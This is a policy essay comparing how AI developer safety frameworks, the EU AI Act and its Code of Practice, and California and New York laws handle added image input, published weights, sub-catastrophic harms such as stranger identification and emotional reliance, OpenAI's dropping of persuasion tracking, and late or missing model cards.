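The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published voluntary deployment guidance in 2023. Its advice depends on how capable the model is and how the developer releases it. Different guidelines therefore apply when a developer moves a model from its own servers to public download, even if the model is unchanged. The guidance also covers harms far smaller than a catastrophe, but nobody enforces it.

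### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep up-to-date technical documentation, which includes the kinds of input and output a model handles. A provider that adds image input must therefore update the documentation, even if it thinks the risk is unchanged. Regulators can request the documentation, and companies that build on the model receive some of the same information, but the provider does not have to publish it. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

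Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each systemic-risk model.

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets these duties and California's. The company commits to reassessing a model and updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Possible causes include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. Under the Code, a developer that makes such a change deliberately should finish the new assessment before releasing the changed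 model.

OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The one-month exception looks too generous, because OpenAI releases models often and an old model can stay on sale long after a better one appears. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra 12 days apart.

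A developer can call a new model similarly safe to one that has been through the full process only if the new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests and has no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. This is a form of inherited assessment, and a better one than the footnote in the GPT-4V card because it requires measurement. But if the quick tests contain only text, adding an image encoder to an unchanged language model will not change its scores, so the comparison is informative only if the tests include images.

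### Recording when a justification may lapse

OpenAI's governance framework also requires the company to record why it considers a model's systemic risk acceptable. The record must include foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold", drawing on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts where available.

For GPT-4V, such a record might have stated that image input added little biological risk as long as the model misread scientific pictures. A much better score on scientific diagrams would then have been a reason to test again. OpenAI later did something similar for GPT-Live by promising to reassess the safeguards before giving the model more tools.

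This is probably the most useful requirement in any of the frameworks for a developer that adds capabilities one at a time. But OpenAI can record only the conditions it foresees, and it doesn't promise to publish them, so outsiders may not notice when one comes true. OpenAI also has to keep checking whether any have. The framework says that it may run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model. The requirement would be much stronger if OpenAI ran these tests on every update and compared the results with the recorded conditions.

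### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must list the model's output modalities, so the list would change if a text model gained speech output but not if it gained the ability to read photographs.

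Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report. The state lets developers decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and the framework is supposed to explain how they decide. OpenAI uses its governance framework for this purpose, but the document does not define a substantial modification. It says only that an updated model or a materially changed risk profile may lead to lighter tests.

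New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so the same question will probably arise there. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Both laws focus on released models, although serious harm can happen before release. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. According to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. A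 transparency report would have done little to prevent the breach, because OpenAI never released one of the two models involved.

### Adding image input, or publishing the weights

To compare the rules, suppose a developer attaches an image encoder to a large text model it already sells, leaving the language model unchanged and doing little extra training. The original text model was below OpenAI's High level but large enough for the laws to apply. In the alternative case, the developer publishes the text model's weights without adding images. The table assumes the developer has adopted each company's framework and signed the EU Code.

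| Rules | Adding image input | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Named as a change that can require a new assessment |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Next Risk Report, or an explanation at release if the model is significantly more capable | Next Risk Report; untested, as Anthropic has not released Claude's weights |
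| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | New assessment if image input is a meaningful new capability | Less clear, because the model has gained no capability |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Same guidelines unless the model moves into a more capable class | Guidelines for open release |
| EU AI Act | Update the listed modalities | Update the listed method of distribution |
| EU Code of Practice | New assessment if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk | Same rule, and harder to avoid because monitoring no longer works |
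| California's SB 53 | New public report if the model is substantially modified | No clear duty to publish a new report for unmodified weights |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |

When a model gains image input, only the EU documentation changes automatically. Under the other frameworks and laws, the developer could plausibly conclude that little extra training means little extra risk, and test nothing. For biology, the developer should still test the model with photographs of failed experiments before relying on the old rating, because such photographs could improve the model's help with troubleshooting. OpenAI's governance framework lists help that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting" among the signs that a model has reached the middle of its three tiers for weapons risk, a tier that matches High.

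A rule triggered by new capabilities may also fail to cover the release of a model's weights, because publishing them changes only the protection around them. OpenAI's framework handles this better than the others because it explicitly mentions the release of weights.

A company other than the original developer can add image input to a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Attaching an image encoder usually takes far less. The original developer may have assessed only text, and the company that adds images may have no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to assess the combined model.

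### Harms that fall below the threshold

None of the companies' capability levels would require the developer to test whether its new camera assistant identifies strangers. OpenAI, for example, tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to lead to harm. The harm must be severe, and deaths or grave injuries count as severe only if they number in the thousands. People must be unable to cause the harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

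A stalker who identifies one woman from a photo does not cause harm on that scale, and neither does a fraudster who imitates a company director's voice to obtain a bank transfer. Tools available in 2021 could sometimes do either task as well.

Emotional reliance is harder to dismiss. If a voice assistant seriously harmed one in 50,000 users, that would be about 3,000 of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week. That could meet the numerical threshold if the injuries were grave enough, but the harm builds up over months and each case is hard to trace to the product. California's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but it counts only harm from a single incident, so 3,000 separate crises would not meet it.

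OpenAI set a high threshold because it wants the gravest risks to get attention in proportion to their size, which is a fair reason. It says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. OpenAI tested face identification in GPT-4V and voice imitation in GPT-4o, but the framework did not require those tests. OpenAI could therefore stop running them, or stop publishing the results, without breaking any commitment in the framework.

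The EU goes somewhat further. Its ban on tools for making intimate deepfakes covers one of the worst of these harms. Signatories to the Code are also asked to look for systemic risks to fundamental rights as well as to life, so a developer could hardly ignore a tool that let millions of people identify strangers. But the Code lists only four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

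### The removal of persuasion

The EU's list includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI dropped the closest equivalent, persuasion, from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Until then, OpenAI rated each major model for persuasion, which is why it tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's votes.

OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the new criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would rely on product rules against political manipulation, monitoring for influence operations, and supporting laws that require records of where AI content came from. Fortune reported that OpenAI's terms would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

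The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that the old Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Publicity campaigns and content labels would do little against such a model. He also asked OpenAI's o3 about the change, and its answer recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. The suggestion is sensible, though a model's answer is weak evidence for it.

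OpenAI had created that category in the same revision for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there and could have done the same with persuasion. OpenAI may be right that GPT-4o was far below the old Critical level. That justified a low rating in 2024, but it is a poor reason to stop measuring persuasion, especially as OpenAI keeps adding more natural voices.

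EU law has since led OpenAI to address harmful manipulation again in its governance framework, but the framework describes the approach as "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but prefers to handle manipulation mainly by monitoring products after release. Monitoring can detect a network of fake accounts, but it is less suited to finding out whether people more readily believe words spoken in a new voice than the same words on a screen. OpenAI could measure that in an experiment before release.

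### Missing and late documentation

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one. On 15 April, when it announced its revised framework, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The two statements are compatible, but the promise commits OpenAI to less if it can decide afterwards which models count as frontier models.

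OpenAI published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 when it added the model to ChatGPT in May. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model added no modality or new way of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3. This is a better reason than the label "frontier" because it refers to features that affect risk, but it leaves out the increase in input length, which might also matter. GPT-4.1 could take in about a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and a longer input gives an attacker more room for a jailbreak or a hidden instruction.

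Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. But Google opened the model to free users within days, so the experimental label was not a reasonable excuse for the delay. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

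Companies published some documents late even though their plans to publish them had not changed. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February, when it extended access to more subscribers. The first paying users therefore used the agent for three weeks before they could read about its resistance to prompt injection. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had only his statement to rely on until the card was published.

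California's law would make some of these delays illegal today. A developer covered by SB 53 has to publish its report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, and the law has no exception for a release its developer calls experimental. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies, though a public finding that they broke the law might deter them more. A case like GPT-4.1 would be harder to decide because it would depend on how much computing power went into the model and whether the developer had substantially modified an earlier one, and the developer knows far more about both than anyone else.
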